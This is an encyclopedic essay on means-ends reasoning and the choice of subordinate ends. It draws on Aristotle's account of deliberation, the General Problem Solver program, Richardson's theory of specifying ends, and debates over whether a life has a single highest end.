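# Means-Ends Reasoning and the Choice of Subordinate Ends

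## Ends, means and the chain between them

Means-ends reasoning is how an agent works out what to do to achieve a goal. The agent is usually a person, but it can also be a group or a computer program. This reasoning is part of practical reason, which *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes as the human capacity to decide what to do through reflection. Philosophers have written about means-ends reasoning since Plato and Aristotle, and artificial intelligence researchers took up a version of it when they began to write programs that plan.

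People with a large end, such as winning a war or making a town healthy, rarely act on it directly. They adopt smaller ends that serve it and then look for ways to achieve those. Whether a plan is sound or foolish depends a good deal on which smaller ends they choose.

### What an end is

An end is what an agent acts for. Psychologists and AI researchers usually call it a "goal". The easiest way to find out someone's end is to ask why they are doing what they are doing. In Aristotle's example from the *Physics*, when we ask why a man is walking, the answer "to be healthy" explains the walking. Some ends are activities, and others are products, such as the ship a shipbuilder works to make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers sometimes use "end" for an action, such as lighting a room, and sometimes for a state of affairs, such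 as the room's being lit. The difference matters little for most purposes.

Wishing for something does not make it an end. Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win a contest, though nothing they do could bring either about. An end guides conduct in a way that a mere wish does not. Wallace and Kiesewetter explain how by comparing intentions with beliefs. A person who believes that the shop is open gives up the belief when she finds it shut. But if she intends to go shopping on Wednesday and notices that she has not yet gone, she keeps the intention and goes when Wednesday comes. In this respect an intention is more like an architect's blueprint, which guides the construction of a building, than like a sketch of a finished one.

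### Aristotle's chain

The classic account of how ends are related comes at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle uses the example of bridle-making. Riders need bridles, so bridle-making falls under the art of riding, as do the other crafts that equip horses. Armies need riders, so riding, like every other military activity, falls under strategy, which aims at victory. Aristotle holds that at each step the higher art's end is preferable to the lower art's, because people pursue the lower end for the sake of the higher.

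A **subordinate end** is one that an agent adopts because it serves a further end. An **overarching end** is one for whose sake an agent pursues its other ends, in some domain or in life as a whole. Planning researchers call a subordinate end a "subgoal", and writers on AI call it an "instrumental goal". The latter contrast it with a "final" or "terminal" goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake.

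Most ends in the middle of a chain are also means to a further end. Good riding is what the bridle is for, and the general wants good riding for the sake of victory. Victory is overarching only within the general's domain, since Aristotle places politics above strategy. He adds that politics determines which branches of knowledge a city's people should study, who should learn them, and up to what point. Similarly, the needs of riders determine both what counts as a good bridle and how many bridles are enough. A higher end therefore limits how far a subordinate end should be pursued.

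Aristotle also thought that the chain has to stop, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, it would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain". But different chains could stop at different ends, so it does not follow that a life has a single overarching end.

### A doctor and her town

Aristotle's chain runs through several people, so the bridle-maker need not care about victory and may make bridles for the pay. The example therefore obscures how one person who holds every link can see what each is for and revise it in light of the others.

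A doctor whose overarching end is the health of her town does not deliberate about whether to heal. According to Aristotle, doctors in general assume that end and consider how to reach it. This doctor considers opening a clinic, which would need money and staff, so raising money and training nurses become possible ends too. The money would serve the town's health only through the clinic, but the nurses could also visit patients at home, so they would be useful even if the clinic never opened.

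Once she adopts any of these as an end, she has to find means to it as well. To raise money she has to find donors, and to find donors she has to write letters. She may spend an evening on the letters without thinking about anybody's health.

### Four ways of being a means

In everyday speech, a means is a tool or a resource. Aristotle's list of means to health in the *Physics* includes both actions, such as purging, and tools, such as surgical instruments. Philosophers now mostly reserve the word for what an agent does, decides or intends, perhaps with the help of tools. In this sense, the doctor's means is raising and spending the money, not the money itself.

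A means is whatever helps to bring about an end, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four ways of helping. A means can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes the light to come on. It can also be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and philosophers call this a constitutive means. A third kind is a precondition that neither causes the end nor forms part of it, such as registering for a conference when the organisers require it for attendance. Finally, a means can remove or prevent an obstacle, as a vaccination prevents an illness that might have kept a pupil from finishing the school year.

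All four appear in the doctor's plans. Treating an infection causes a patient to recover. The recovered patient's health is part of the town's health, which consists largely in the health of its residents. Raising money meets a precondition for the clinic. Getting the council to close a contaminated well prevents next summer's fever.

Aristotle already had part of this list. He wrote that things that produce or preserve a good, or prevent its contrary, are good only in a secondary sense, by reference to the good they serve. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he warned against confusing the kinds. The necessary conditions of health are not health, he wrote, and some of them, such as breathing and being awake, are conditions of nearly everything a person does, good or bad. He traced disputes about happiness to this confusion, because some people take the things without which happiness is impossible to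 be parts of happiness. The doctor would make the same mistake if she counted the clinic as part of the town's health, since a town can have a clinic and still be full of sick people.

A means is *necessary* if the agent cannot reach the end without it, and *sufficient* if taking it is enough to reach the end. Flying is a sufficient means of getting to Alaska but not a necessary one, because one can also go by sea. Real options are often neither, as with the clinic, since the town might grow healthier without it and might stay sick with it. A means need only have some chance of helping, so a grant application that will probably fail can still be a means to the clinic.

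### Wanting a thing for itself and for something further

People want some things both as ends in themselves and as means to something else. Plato, in the *Republic*, divides goods into three classes. People welcome harmless pleasures for their own sake, whatever follows from them. They put up with physical training, medical treatment and money-making only for the results. They want knowledge, sight and health both for themselves and for what they bring.

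Aristotle's test for the middle class of ends is whether we would still choose the thing if nothing resulted from it. He thinks that honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues pass, although people also choose them for the sake of happiness, and that happiness is the only thing nobody chooses for the sake of anything else. The doctor can ask the same question about her own projects. She may love teaching and be willing to train nurses even if the town had plenty, but she would not write to donors if there were nothing to pay for.

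A subordinate end is therefore one that serves a further end, whether or not the agent also wants it for itself. "Instrumental" often has a narrower meaning. *Why Be Good?*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page on the passage from Plato, defines instrumental goods as those that are valuable *only* insofar as they help us achieve some other good. Writers on AI also tend to divide goals into two kinds. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, uses opening a car door in order to drive somewhere as its example of an instrumental goal, and enjoying chocolate as its example of a terminal one. Those cases are clear, but health, the doctor's own overarching end, is less so. It belongs to Plato's middle class because her neighbours are glad to be well and also need to be well in order to work.

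### Coherence and reasons

Asking whether a plan is rational can mean asking whether the agent's attitudes fit together, which is a question of **coherence**, or whether the agent has good **reason** to do what it is doing. A person who intends something terrible and goes about it efficiently can have coherent attitudes without having good reason to act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, intends to start one, and knows that intending to press a certain button will do it. If he then intends to press the button, his attitudes are perfectly coherent, but whether he ought to intend this is disputed. A desire-based theory derives an agent's reasons from what the agent most strongly wants, so it implies that he ought to. A value-based theory derives them from what is worth achieving, whether or not anyone wants it, so it presumably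 does not. Many readers will find the desire-based verdict hard to accept, but we can see that his attitudes are coherent without settling which theory is right.

In 1983, the philosopher Stephen Darwall gave the example of a killer whose attitudes do not fit together. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. On Darwall's account, the fault in Jo's thinking lies in the combination of her attitudes, and it implies nothing about what she has reason to do. He rejected the explanation that her intention gives her a strong reason to use the cleaver, which she is ignoring. If it did, anyone could create strong reasons for an atrocity just by deciding to commit it.

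The gap can also arise when the end is good. In an example from Aristotle's discussion of ignorance, a person gives someone a draught to save him, and it kills him. The giver's attitudes cohere, because she intends to save the man and believes that the draught will do it. If reasons depend on the facts, she had a decisive reason not to give it, but if they depend on her evidence, she may have had good reason to give it.

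A person can be skilled at taking the means to an end whether or not the end is good. Kant held in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* that the rules a physician follows to cure a patient and those a poisoner follows to ensure a death are equally good as ways of achieving each person's purpose.

The two questions also call for different information. Suppose that someone intends to go to medical school, believes she must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it. An observer can tell that these attitudes clash without knowing anything else about her. To judge whether medical school is a sensible plan, the observer would need to know what she has learned about her chances, the costs, and whether she would like being a doctor. Philosophers say that her attitudes lack means-end coherence, though they disagree about why such coherence matters.

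Philosophers also disagree about how deep the distinction between coherence and responding to reasons goes. Some, including John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence. Others, such as Ralph Wedgwood, argue that coherence and a proper response to one's available reasons are ultimately the same thing. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep divide between the two. However this debate is settled, a poisoner's plan can be perfectly coherent, and a doctor with an admirable end can fail to intend the steps she believes it requires.

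### A borrowed claim

Subordinate ends need explaining because they guide thought and effort just as other ends do, yet the agent's reason to pursue them comes from further ends. The doctor has reason to raise money because she has reason to open the clinic, and she has reason to open the clinic because she has reason to care about the town's health. If a benefactor gives her a fully paid-for clinic, she no longer has a reason to raise money for it.

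Arbital points out that an event's instrumental value depends on what comes after it, so adding up the instrumental value along a chain gives no meaningful total, because the same value may be counted several times. If the clinic would spare the town a hundred cases of fever, the money and the building are each worth having for those hundred cases, but adding the two together would wrongly give two hundred. If closing the well ends the fever first, the money and the building both lose that part of their value at once, even if the doctor keeps writing to donors out of habit.

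## Working backward from an end to a first step

The doctor has to reason backward from the health of her town to an evening of letter-writing. She asks what would produce the result she wants, then what would produce that, until she comes to something she can do. Aristotle calls this kind of search deliberation (*Nicomachean Ethics*, Book III, chapter 3). Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described a computer program that works in much the same way in the magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959). Programmers have to spell out every step, so the program makes it easier to see what the method needs and where it fails.

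### What people deliberate about

Aristotle begins with what people don't deliberate about. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, because nothing anyone does will change them. The same is true of droughts, the lucky discovery of treasure, and the past, since nobody can now choose to have sacked Troy. He also excludes other people's affairs, saying that no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians.

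Aristotle says that agents deliberate about things they can bring about by their own efforts, but not when the rules leave no doubt, as with how to write the letters of the alphabet. He thinks that people deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because they have worked out the rules of navigation less exactly. Agents deliberate when they have some influence over the result but no sure method of achieving it. On important questions, he says, we call in advisers because we distrust our own ability to decide.

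### The search

Aristotle's procedure has five steps:

1. Assume the end.
2. Ask how, and by what means, one could reach it.
3. If several means would work, ask which would do so most easily and best.
4. If only one would work, ask how it would produce the end, and by what means one could get *it*.
5. Keep going until the search arrives at something one can do oneself, or at an impossibility.

Subordinate ends arise at the fourth step. Suppose the doctor decides that a clinic is the only way to make her town healthy. She now treats the clinic as an end, just as she treated health, and asking the same question repeatedly leads her to the letters. She has paper and a free evening, so she can stop searching. In Aristotle's phrase, a person stops asking how to act once he has brought "the moving principle back to himself".

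He defines the possible broadly, to include what our friends can do for us, because the request starts with us. If the doctor's brother is a builder who will help when asked, putting up a wall is within her power even if she has never laid a brick.

Aristotle says that we give up the search when we reach something impossible, such as needing money we cannot get. He does not explain how much we give up. A doctor who cannot raise money has to abandon the clinic, but she can still go back a step and ask whether something cheaper, such as closing the contaminated well, would help. Aristotle would probably expect her to do this, since he allows that an end may have several means.

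Aristotle also sets a lower limit on deliberation. People tell by perception whether this thing is bread and whether the baker has baked it properly. If they had to deliberate about such facts, he says, they would go on forever. The doctor deliberating about how to find donors just looks to see whether there is ink in the bottle.

### The comparison with geometry

Aristotle compares the person who deliberates to someone analysing a geometrical construction. He gives no example, but one would be drawing a circle through three points, A, B and C. The geometer supposes that she already has the circle and asks what she would need to draw it. She would need its centre, which is equally far from all three points. It must therefore lie on both the line of points equally far from A and B and the line of points equally far from B and C. So she needs those two lines, which she knows how to draw with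 a ruler and compasses.

The analysis ends there, and she first draws the two lines she thought of last. This is what Aristotle means when he says the last thing in the order of analysis is first in the "order of becoming". The doctor thinks of health, then the clinic, then money, then donors, then letters. She acts in the opposite order and writes the letters first.

The example also shows how an end can turn out to be impossible. If A, B and C lie on a straight line, the two lines that should cross at the centre are parallel, so no circle passes through all three points and the geometer can stop looking.

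Aristotle says that all deliberation is investigation, but that some investigation, such as the mathematical kind, is not deliberation. One difference is that the geometer can be certain that the centre is where her two lines cross. Deliberation concerns things that usually but not always turn out the same way, so the doctor may write excellent letters and still receive no money.

The doctor's backward steps are also harder to retrace than the geometer's. Any point on both of the geometer's lines is equally far from A, B and C, so the condition she needs to meet is also sufficient. The doctor needs money to open a clinic, but money isn't enough, because she also needs nurses and a building. Aristotle describes a single line of steps, but most real plans branch, and an agent who follows one branch to its end can easily forget the others.

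### Fixed in one inquiry and open in another

In W. D. Ross's translation, Aristotle says that we deliberate "not about ends but about means". The Greek that Ross translates as "means" is closer to "the things toward the end", a broader phrase that can include parts of the end as well as tools or causes that bring it about.

Aristotle's examples support only the claim that people take the end of their job for granted while doing it. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, an orator about whether to persuade, or a statesman about whether to produce law and order. This does not mean that people cannot reason about what to pursue. A doctor may still ask whether to go on practising medicine, perhaps because her family needs her at home. She then holds her family's good fixed, and healing people is one of the options.

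A subordinate end is often fixed in one inquiry and open in another. While the doctor is writing to donors, she assumes that she is going to raise money and asks only how. A month earlier, when she was working out how to get a clinic, raising money was only one option, and she might have decided to ask the council for an empty building instead. If no donor replies, she can reconsider whether to raise money at all. Every inquiry has to hold something fixed to judge the options against, but it need not be the same thing each time. These lines of the *Ethics* do not settle whether any end stays fixed in *every* inquiry.

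### How the reasoning ends in action

A person could complete this search and still do nothing. In Chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle asks why thought is sometimes followed by action and sometimes not. In one of his examples, a man needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat.

A coat has to be made in steps, however. Aristotle adds that if there is to be a coat, there must first be B, and if B, then A, so the man gets A to begin with. Aristotle doesn't say what the letters stand for, but if B is cloth and A is thread, the man who has concluded that he must make a coat starts by getting thread. Aristotle says that the conclusion of such reasoning *is* an action, and that it follows straight away unless something prevents it.

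He divides the premises into those "of the good" and those "of the possible". The man's need for a coat belongs to the first kind, and the availability of thread belongs to the second. The man acts only when both premises hold, because his need for a coat gives him a reason to fetch thread, and he can fetch it only if some is within reach.

People do much of this reasoning without deliberating. A person who thinks that walking is good for people does not stop to add that he is a person. A thirsty person who sees a drink simply drinks it, because desire takes the place of inquiry.

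Philosophers call these examples "practical syllogisms", a name Aristotle does not use, and have traditionally read them as describing how people deliberate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), Klaus Corcilius argues instead that Aristotle is explaining what sets an animal's body in motion, whether human or insect. When an animal wants something and perceives it within reach, the perception triggers the desire, and the desire moves the animal. Martha Nussbaum, among others, has read the chapter differently. The dispute matters less for the coat example, because Corcilius accepts that this man deliberates. On his reading, the man's reasoning leads him to see something he wants and can have now, and seeing it triggers his desire and moves him, as in any other animal.

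### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), dates from 1957, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Allen Newell*. It grew out of an earlier program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon say a problem exists when someone wants an outcome and does not immediately know how to get it, which is close to Aristotle's view of when people deliberate.

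GPS works on *objects* and *operators*. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are the rules for rewriting them. The program has three types of goal, and each type leads to others:

- To **transform** one object into another, GPS compares the two and looks for the most important difference between them. It sets itself the goal of reducing that difference, and then the goal of transforming the result into the object it wants.
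- To **reduce** a difference, it looks for an operator that affects differences of that kind and sets itself the goal of applying it.
- To **apply** an operator, it checks whether the object meets the operator's conditions. If it does not, GPS sets itself the goal of transforming the object into one that does.

Applying an operator can therefore lead back to transforming an object, and the cycle starts again one level down. Newell, Shaw and Simon call this means-ends analysis. They thought it worth removing a difficult difference even if this created new ones, as long as the new ones were easier.

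Their best-known illustration is a piece of everyday reasoning, which they did not run on the computer. A parent wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. But his car won't work without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the shop does not know that he needs one, and a telephone would let him tell it. The subgoals pile up like this:

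| Goal | What stands in the way | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the boy to nursery school | Distance | Driving the car |
| 2. Get the car working | The battery | A new battery from the repair shop |
| 3. Get the shop to fit one | The shop does not know about the problem | Telling the shop |
| 4. Tell the shop | The parent has no contact with it | The telephone |

Programmers call such a pile of goals a stack, because the last goal added is the first removed. The parent calls the shop, the shop fits the battery, the car works, and he drives his son to school. He uses a telephone to solve a problem of distance, and each step makes sense only in light of the goal above it in the stack.

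In one logic problem, GPS had to turn the formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It first detected that R was at the wrong end and applied a rule for swapping the two halves, which gave "if not P then Q, and R". Next it detected an "if" where it needed an "or". The first rule it found for changing connectives applied only to formulas that already had an "or". To use that rule, GPS would have had to turn the "if" into an "or", which was the problem it had started with, so it rejected the subgoal as no easier than the goal above it. The next rule turned "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and swapping P and Q then produced the target formula. The solution took three applications of rules and sixteen goals. Newell, Shaw and Simon admit that their examples keep close to the correct path and understate how much trial and error the program uses.

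They built GPS to imitate college students who talked aloud as they solved logic problems, so it was also a theory of human thinking. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepted that means-ends problem solving can serve as a general description of how human thought is organised. He held that the account also needed a measure of each mental rule's strength to explain why people's performance varies and improves with practice.

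### How close the program is to Aristotle

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig remark in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that GPS implemented Aristotle's method. The two are indeed alike, since the parent and the doctor both take an end for granted, ask what would bring it about, make that their new end, and stop when they reach something they can simply do.

Aristotle's deliberator works all the way back before doing anything, whereas GPS works back only until it finds a rule it can apply. It then applies the rule and compares the new formula with the target formula, so it alternates between working backward and moving forward. Aristotle also tells us to ask which of several means is easiest and best, while in the logic example GPS tries the first suitable rule it finds and moves on to the next if that one fails. The program's worked examples come from logic and trigonometry,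 where a rule gives the same result every time, so Aristotle would have counted them as investigation but not as deliberation.

### What the search needs and where it fails

Both versions of the method need a definite end. GPS cannot look for differences until it has a description of the goal object, and the doctor cannot compare the present town with "a healthy town" until he or she decides what would count as one.

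The agent must also already know what its possible actions do. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave GPS its rules, a table showing which differences each rule affects, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty. They thought a program could work out the table by comparing the two sides of each rule, but it would still need the rules. Similarly, if the doctor does not know that the well is causing the fever, she cannot reason backward from health to closing the well.

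Even when the agent has all this, the search can reach a dead end. GPS can then ignore the useless formula and try another rule, losing only time. People often discover a dead end after they have started to act. If the doctor spends the donors' money on a building and then learns that no nurses will come, she cannot go back to where she was.

Searches can also go in circles. The parent would be stuck if he could reach the repair shop only by car, because the car won't run without the battery he needs from the shop. GPS avoids some circles by rejecting any subgoal that is no easier than the one it serves. But some problems can be solved only through a step that is just as hard, and GPS misses those solutions. A separate problem is that a step can undo the work of an earlier one.

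The most general difficulty is the number of possible steps, because the exploration a problem requires usually grows exponentially with the length of its solution, according to Newell, Shaw and Simon. GPS had twelve rules for logic. If it could use any of them at every step, there would be nearly three million sequences of six steps. Two problems of three steps each would have only 3,456 sequences between them, so a good subgoal halfway along greatly reduces the search.

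Means-ends analysis is poor at finding that halfway point because, as its inventors Newell, Shaw and Simon put it, it sees "only one step ahead". They therefore gave GPS a second method, called planning. The program leaves out some of the detail, such as the order of the letters and whether an "and" or an "or" joins them, solves the simpler problem, and uses that solution as an outline for solving the full one. In their example, the program produced several outlines. The first looked sound but failed when GPS put the detail back in, and the second worked. The inventors accepted that planning would waste some time on such illusory plans, but still thought it a very powerful method.

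## Making a general end definite

So far the doctor has looked for means to "the health of her town," but that could mean that fewer people die each year, that fewer are in pain, or that most adults are fit for work. Closing the contaminated well would prevent the most deaths, while a clinic for bad backs and bad teeth would relieve more pain. Which she should prefer depends on what she means by health. "Living well" is even vaguer, since people who agree that they want it live in very different ways.

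**Specification** means making a general end definite by settling what would count as achieving it. The doctor specifies her end if, for example, she decides that a healthy town is one where few people are ever too ill to work. Since the 1960s, several philosophers have argued that much practical reasoning takes this form. Some add that Aristotle recognized this, even though he said that we deliberate only about means.

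### Parts of the end

Aurel Kolnai disagreed with that remark in a 1961–62 paper titled "Deliberation is of Ends". His everyday examples included buying an encyclopaedia, taking a holiday and relieving a headache. Cammack (2013) says in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* that Kolnai eventually distinguished such ends from the "themes" or "interests" behind them. In those terms, the clinic is an end that the doctor deliberates about and chooses, and her concern for health is the theme that guides her.

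In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980, first published 1975–76) argued that the Greek phrase Ross translates as "means", literally "things toward the end", covers constitutive means as well as causal ones. If he is right, someone who asks what a good life consists in is deliberating about things toward the end, and Aristotle's denial that we deliberate about ends means only that nobody deliberates about whether to live well.

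Wiggins starts from vague wants, such as the desire for a satisfying profession, an interesting holiday or an amusing evening. A person with a free evening may know exactly how to get to the theatre, the pub and the river, but not know which of them would give him the evening he wants. Wiggins concludes, in a line Cammack quotes: "Till the specification is available there is no room for means."

### What makes one end a specification of another

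Not every narrower end is a specification of a wider one. Henry Richardson, who gave specification its name, set out conditions for telling the difference. He wrote them for "norms", which include both rules and ends. As Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, reports them, there are three:

1. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the general one.
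2. The narrower norm must add something of substance, such as who, where, when, how or by what means. It is not enough to change "all" to "some" or to write in an exception.
3. The additions must be relevant to the general norm.

Most norms have exceptions, so Richardson applies the first condition to each norm's "absolute counterpart", which is the same norm read as if it had none.

If the doctor proposes to rid the town of fever, the proposal fails the first condition, because many people in a town without fever could still have consumption. Freedom from fever is part of the town's health, and so a constitutive means to it, but it does not specify the whole of that health. "Make some of the town healthy" fails the second condition, and "make the town healthy and famous for its gardens" fails the third.

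A better definition of the doctor's end would be that, for the next twenty years, the town's residents and the farmhands who lodge there at harvest should seldom be too ill to work or enjoy company, and that nobody should be treated against his will. If she achieved all that, she would have made the town healthy. Before she looks for means, she has now decided whose health she is after and for how long, and has ruled out compulsory treatment.

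But other proposals would pass as well. The doctor might aim at a town where nobody is ever ill. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Richardson chooses between such proposals by how well each one coheres with the agent's other ends and convictions. To abolish illness, the doctor would have to close the tavern, inspect every kitchen and turn travellers away. This proposal does badly on Richardson's test because she also wants her neighbours to run their own lives and the harvest to come in.

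She can also test a proposal against particular cases. The old weaver has lost the sight of one eye, but he works every day and sings in the choir, and she is sure that he is not part of the town's health problem. A proposal that counted him as part of that problem would lose support. Coherence involves explanation as well as consistency, so it counts in favour of "able to work and enjoy company" that it explains why she cares about both the well and the bad backs.

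The test can also change her other ends. After a bad outbreak, she might decide that letting neighbours run their own lives is compatible with keeping travellers out for three weeks.

Writers on medical ethics have used specification to deal with conflicts between principles. In Furlan's example, a patient refuses a treatment that would help him, so respecting his choice conflicts with doing him good. Specification adds detail to both principles instead of weighing them against each other. The details cover whether the patient is competent to decide and how large and certain the benefit is. If specification works, the more detailed principles no longer conflict.

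### Discovery, choice or reasoning

A sceptic can argue that the doctor did not reason about what to do. On this view, either there was already a fact about what a healthy town is and she merely discovered it, as she might discover what causes the fever, or there was no such fact and she merely picked the account she liked.

Cammack thinks we discover the highest end, at least, rather than choose it. On her reading of Aristotle, nature determines what human flourishing consists in, so a life without friends is poorer whatever anyone decides. She also denies that people need to define their ends before looking for means, and she treats defining them as philosophy. Someone who wants an amusing evening can turn down a trip to the pub, a game of pool or a night of television without defining "amusing evening".

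She is right that people can choose without a definition. But the well and the clinic would produce different results, so if the doctor picks the clinic as the better route to health, she has taken a view on how much relieving pain counts compared with preventing deaths, even if she never states it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to work out how many people each would help, but not to decide whether the farmhands count as part of the town.

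Cammack accepts that questions of this kind, such as whether doctors should prolong life no matter what or try to spare pain, are practical and open. She assigns them to the community, which answers them through law and custom. This does limit what the doctor may settle alone, since the council might have views about the farmhands. But the council would then have to reason about what the end consists in.

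The charge of arbitrary choice is harder to answer. Richardson had complained that weighing principles by intuition is arbitrary. Furlan replies that specification has the same problem, because a principle can usually be specified in many ways. To decide which of two conflicting principles should give way, one must already have decided which matters more. The doctor did this when she ruled out treating people against their will.

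However, she can give reasons for that clause. She respects her neighbours' choices in other matters, and people who fear compulsion hide their illnesses. Coherence does not guarantee a single answer, since a colleague with different ends might arrive at a different but equally coherent account. Some choices between good specifications may therefore be arbitrary, as a choice between two equally good sites for the clinic would be, but rejecting bad specifications is not.

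Furlan also thinks that a specification cannot both stay faithful to the original norm and change its content, as Richardson wants it to. For ends, at least, this problem looks less serious. When the doctor adds a time limit, she changes what she aims at, but if she succeeds she will still have achieved her original end. If she had always counted the farmhands and now leaves them out, she could achieve the new end without achieving the original one, and she should admit that she has revised her end.

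Furlan doubts that anyone could write a complete specification, because the circumstances that might matter are potentially infinite. The doctor only needs an end definite enough to help her decide between the well and the clinic, and she can add to it when a new case comes up.

### What Aristotle's text allows

Even if people reason about what their ends consist in, Aristotle may not have been describing this in Book III, chapter 3. He describes a search that goes back to a "first cause", and he says that actions are for the sake of things other than themselves, which fits causes of an end better than parts of it. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, therefore took the chapter to be about finding means to an end one already has, and criticised it as an incomplete account of practical thinking.

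Cammack also argues that if "things toward the end" includes what the end consists in, "deliberating about the end" has no separate meaning, and it becomes hard to see why Aristotle distinguished the two. She adds that when Aristotle investigates happiness, he says he is searching, defining or examining, never deliberating. Wiggins cites one passage of the *Metaphysics* and two of the *Politics* for the wider sense of "toward the end". Martha Nussbaum cites the same three and one more, and Cammack replies that the Greek verb for deliberating occurs in none of the four.

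Book VI better supports the wider reading. There Aristotle describes the person of practical wisdom as someone who deliberates well about what conduces "to the good life in general". In the same chapter he says that good action is itself an end. If acting well is part of living well, someone who deliberates about how to live well is deliberating about parts of the end as well as its causes.

Hardie finds another kind of reasoning in Book III, chapter 1, where a tyrant holds a man's family and orders him to do something shameful. The man has to work out what to accept in return for what. Hardie calls this setting priorities, and thinks Aristotle cannot have had it in mind when he wrote that we deliberate only about means.

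Chapter 3 of Book III is therefore probably narrower, on its own, than Wiggins wanted. But Aristotle clearly thought people could reason about what living well consists in. Cammack agrees, since she holds that he treated deliberation as only one kind of reasoning. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which kinds of reasoning he would have called "deliberation".

### The argument for one highest end

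The doctor can also ask what she wants a healthy town *for*. Aristotle thought that such questions lead up to a single end for a whole life. At the start of Book I, chapter 2, he says that if there is an end we want for itself, and we want everything else for its sake, that end must be the chief good. He also supposes that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, since that would leave desire empty.

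Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, among others, accused Aristotle of a fallacy here. On their reading, he moves from "every chain of ends stops somewhere" to "there is one place where every chain stops". This does not follow, just as the fact that every resident has a mother does not imply that one woman is the mother of them all. Green, in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, notes that some critics find the mistake in the opening lines of the *Ethics* and others in this later sentence.

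Hardie replied that Aristotle was saying what would follow if there were only one such end, not trying to prove that there is. This fits chapter 7, where Aristotle allows that there may be several. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, a lecture first published in 1974, objected that if Aristotle is only supposing that there is one highest end, his remark about empty desire seems to have no purpose. Vranas (2005) quotes this objection in *Aristotle on the Best Good*.

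Vranas, building on a paper by Michael Wedin, found a purpose for it. Call an end *universal* if people pursue every end because of it, and *non-instrumental* if they do not pursue it because of any other end. Aristotle's first supposition is that there is a universal end, and his second is that there is a non-instrumental one. The proof that these are the same end is short:

1. Let *a* be a universal end. People pursue every other end because of *a*, so no end except *a* can be non-instrumental.
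2. Some end is non-instrumental, by the second supposition. It must be *a*.
3. If another end *b* were also universal, people would pursue *a* because of *b*, and *a* would not be non-instrumental. So *a* is the only universal end.

Without the second supposition, there could be two universal ends, each pursued because of the other, and neither would be *the* chief good. On this reading the sentence is valid and every part of it is needed.

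Vranas admits that one flaw remains. Aristotle supports his second supposition by saying that the series would otherwise be endless, but it could instead be circular. A man might work to earn money, earn money to eat, and eat to have the strength to work. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe answer that he would then gain nothing he wanted for itself. Vranas in effect replies that an end in a circle can also be wanted for its own sake, since the man might also enjoy his dinner.

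*The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* offers a more modest defence, which treats ends as a branching tree with one highest good at the top. Aristotle can then allow several trees, each with its own highest good. The doctor might have one tree for her work and another for her family.

None of these defences shows that anyone has a single highest end. Aristotle's case for such an end rests on the ranking of the crafts, with politics at the top, which is better evidence of how a city is organised than of what its people want. In a passage of the *Eudemian Ethics* that Hardie quotes, Aristotle says instead that it is very foolish not to organise one's life around some end. This is advice about how to live, and it could be good even if few people follow it.

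### A dominant end or an inclusive one

Hardie thought the advice to organise a life around one end was ambiguous. It could mean giving first place to a single object, as Disraeli did with political ambition and Henry James with the novel. It could also mean planning how to achieve many things, giving each its due place. Hardie called the first kind of end **dominant** and the second **inclusive**.

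The *Ethics* contains evidence for both the dominant and the inclusive view. In Book X Aristotle says that complete happiness lies in contemplation, the activity of understanding the highest truths. But in Book I he says that the end of politics includes the ends of the other arts. He also says we should not count happiness as one good among others, because adding even the smallest further good would then make it more desirable. Hardie concluded that Aristotle officially held the dominant view and glimpsed the inclusive one only occasionally. Hardie thought the official view mistaken, since giving up everything else would be too great a sacrifice "even for philosophy".

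Ackrill argued that the inclusive view was Aristotle's own. On his reading, we can choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness because happiness consists of activities that are ends in themselves. Nobody seeks happiness for the sake of anything further because it already includes every such end. Richardson (1992) read Aristotle's remarks about choosing these ends for both reasons as mainly about how the ends guide action, and less about where their value comes from.

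Richard Kraut, in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), denied that happiness is a collection of goods. He held that it consists only in virtuous activity, ideally contemplation and otherwise the exercise of virtues such as justice and courage. On his view, people need friends and money to act well, but these are not parts of happiness. Gabriel Richardson Lear, in *Happy Lives and the Highest Good* (2004), also made contemplation the highest good but explained differently how other activities serve it. She argued that one activity can be for the sake of another by approximating it. A just or courageous act resembles contemplation because it expresses a grasp of the truth about what to do.

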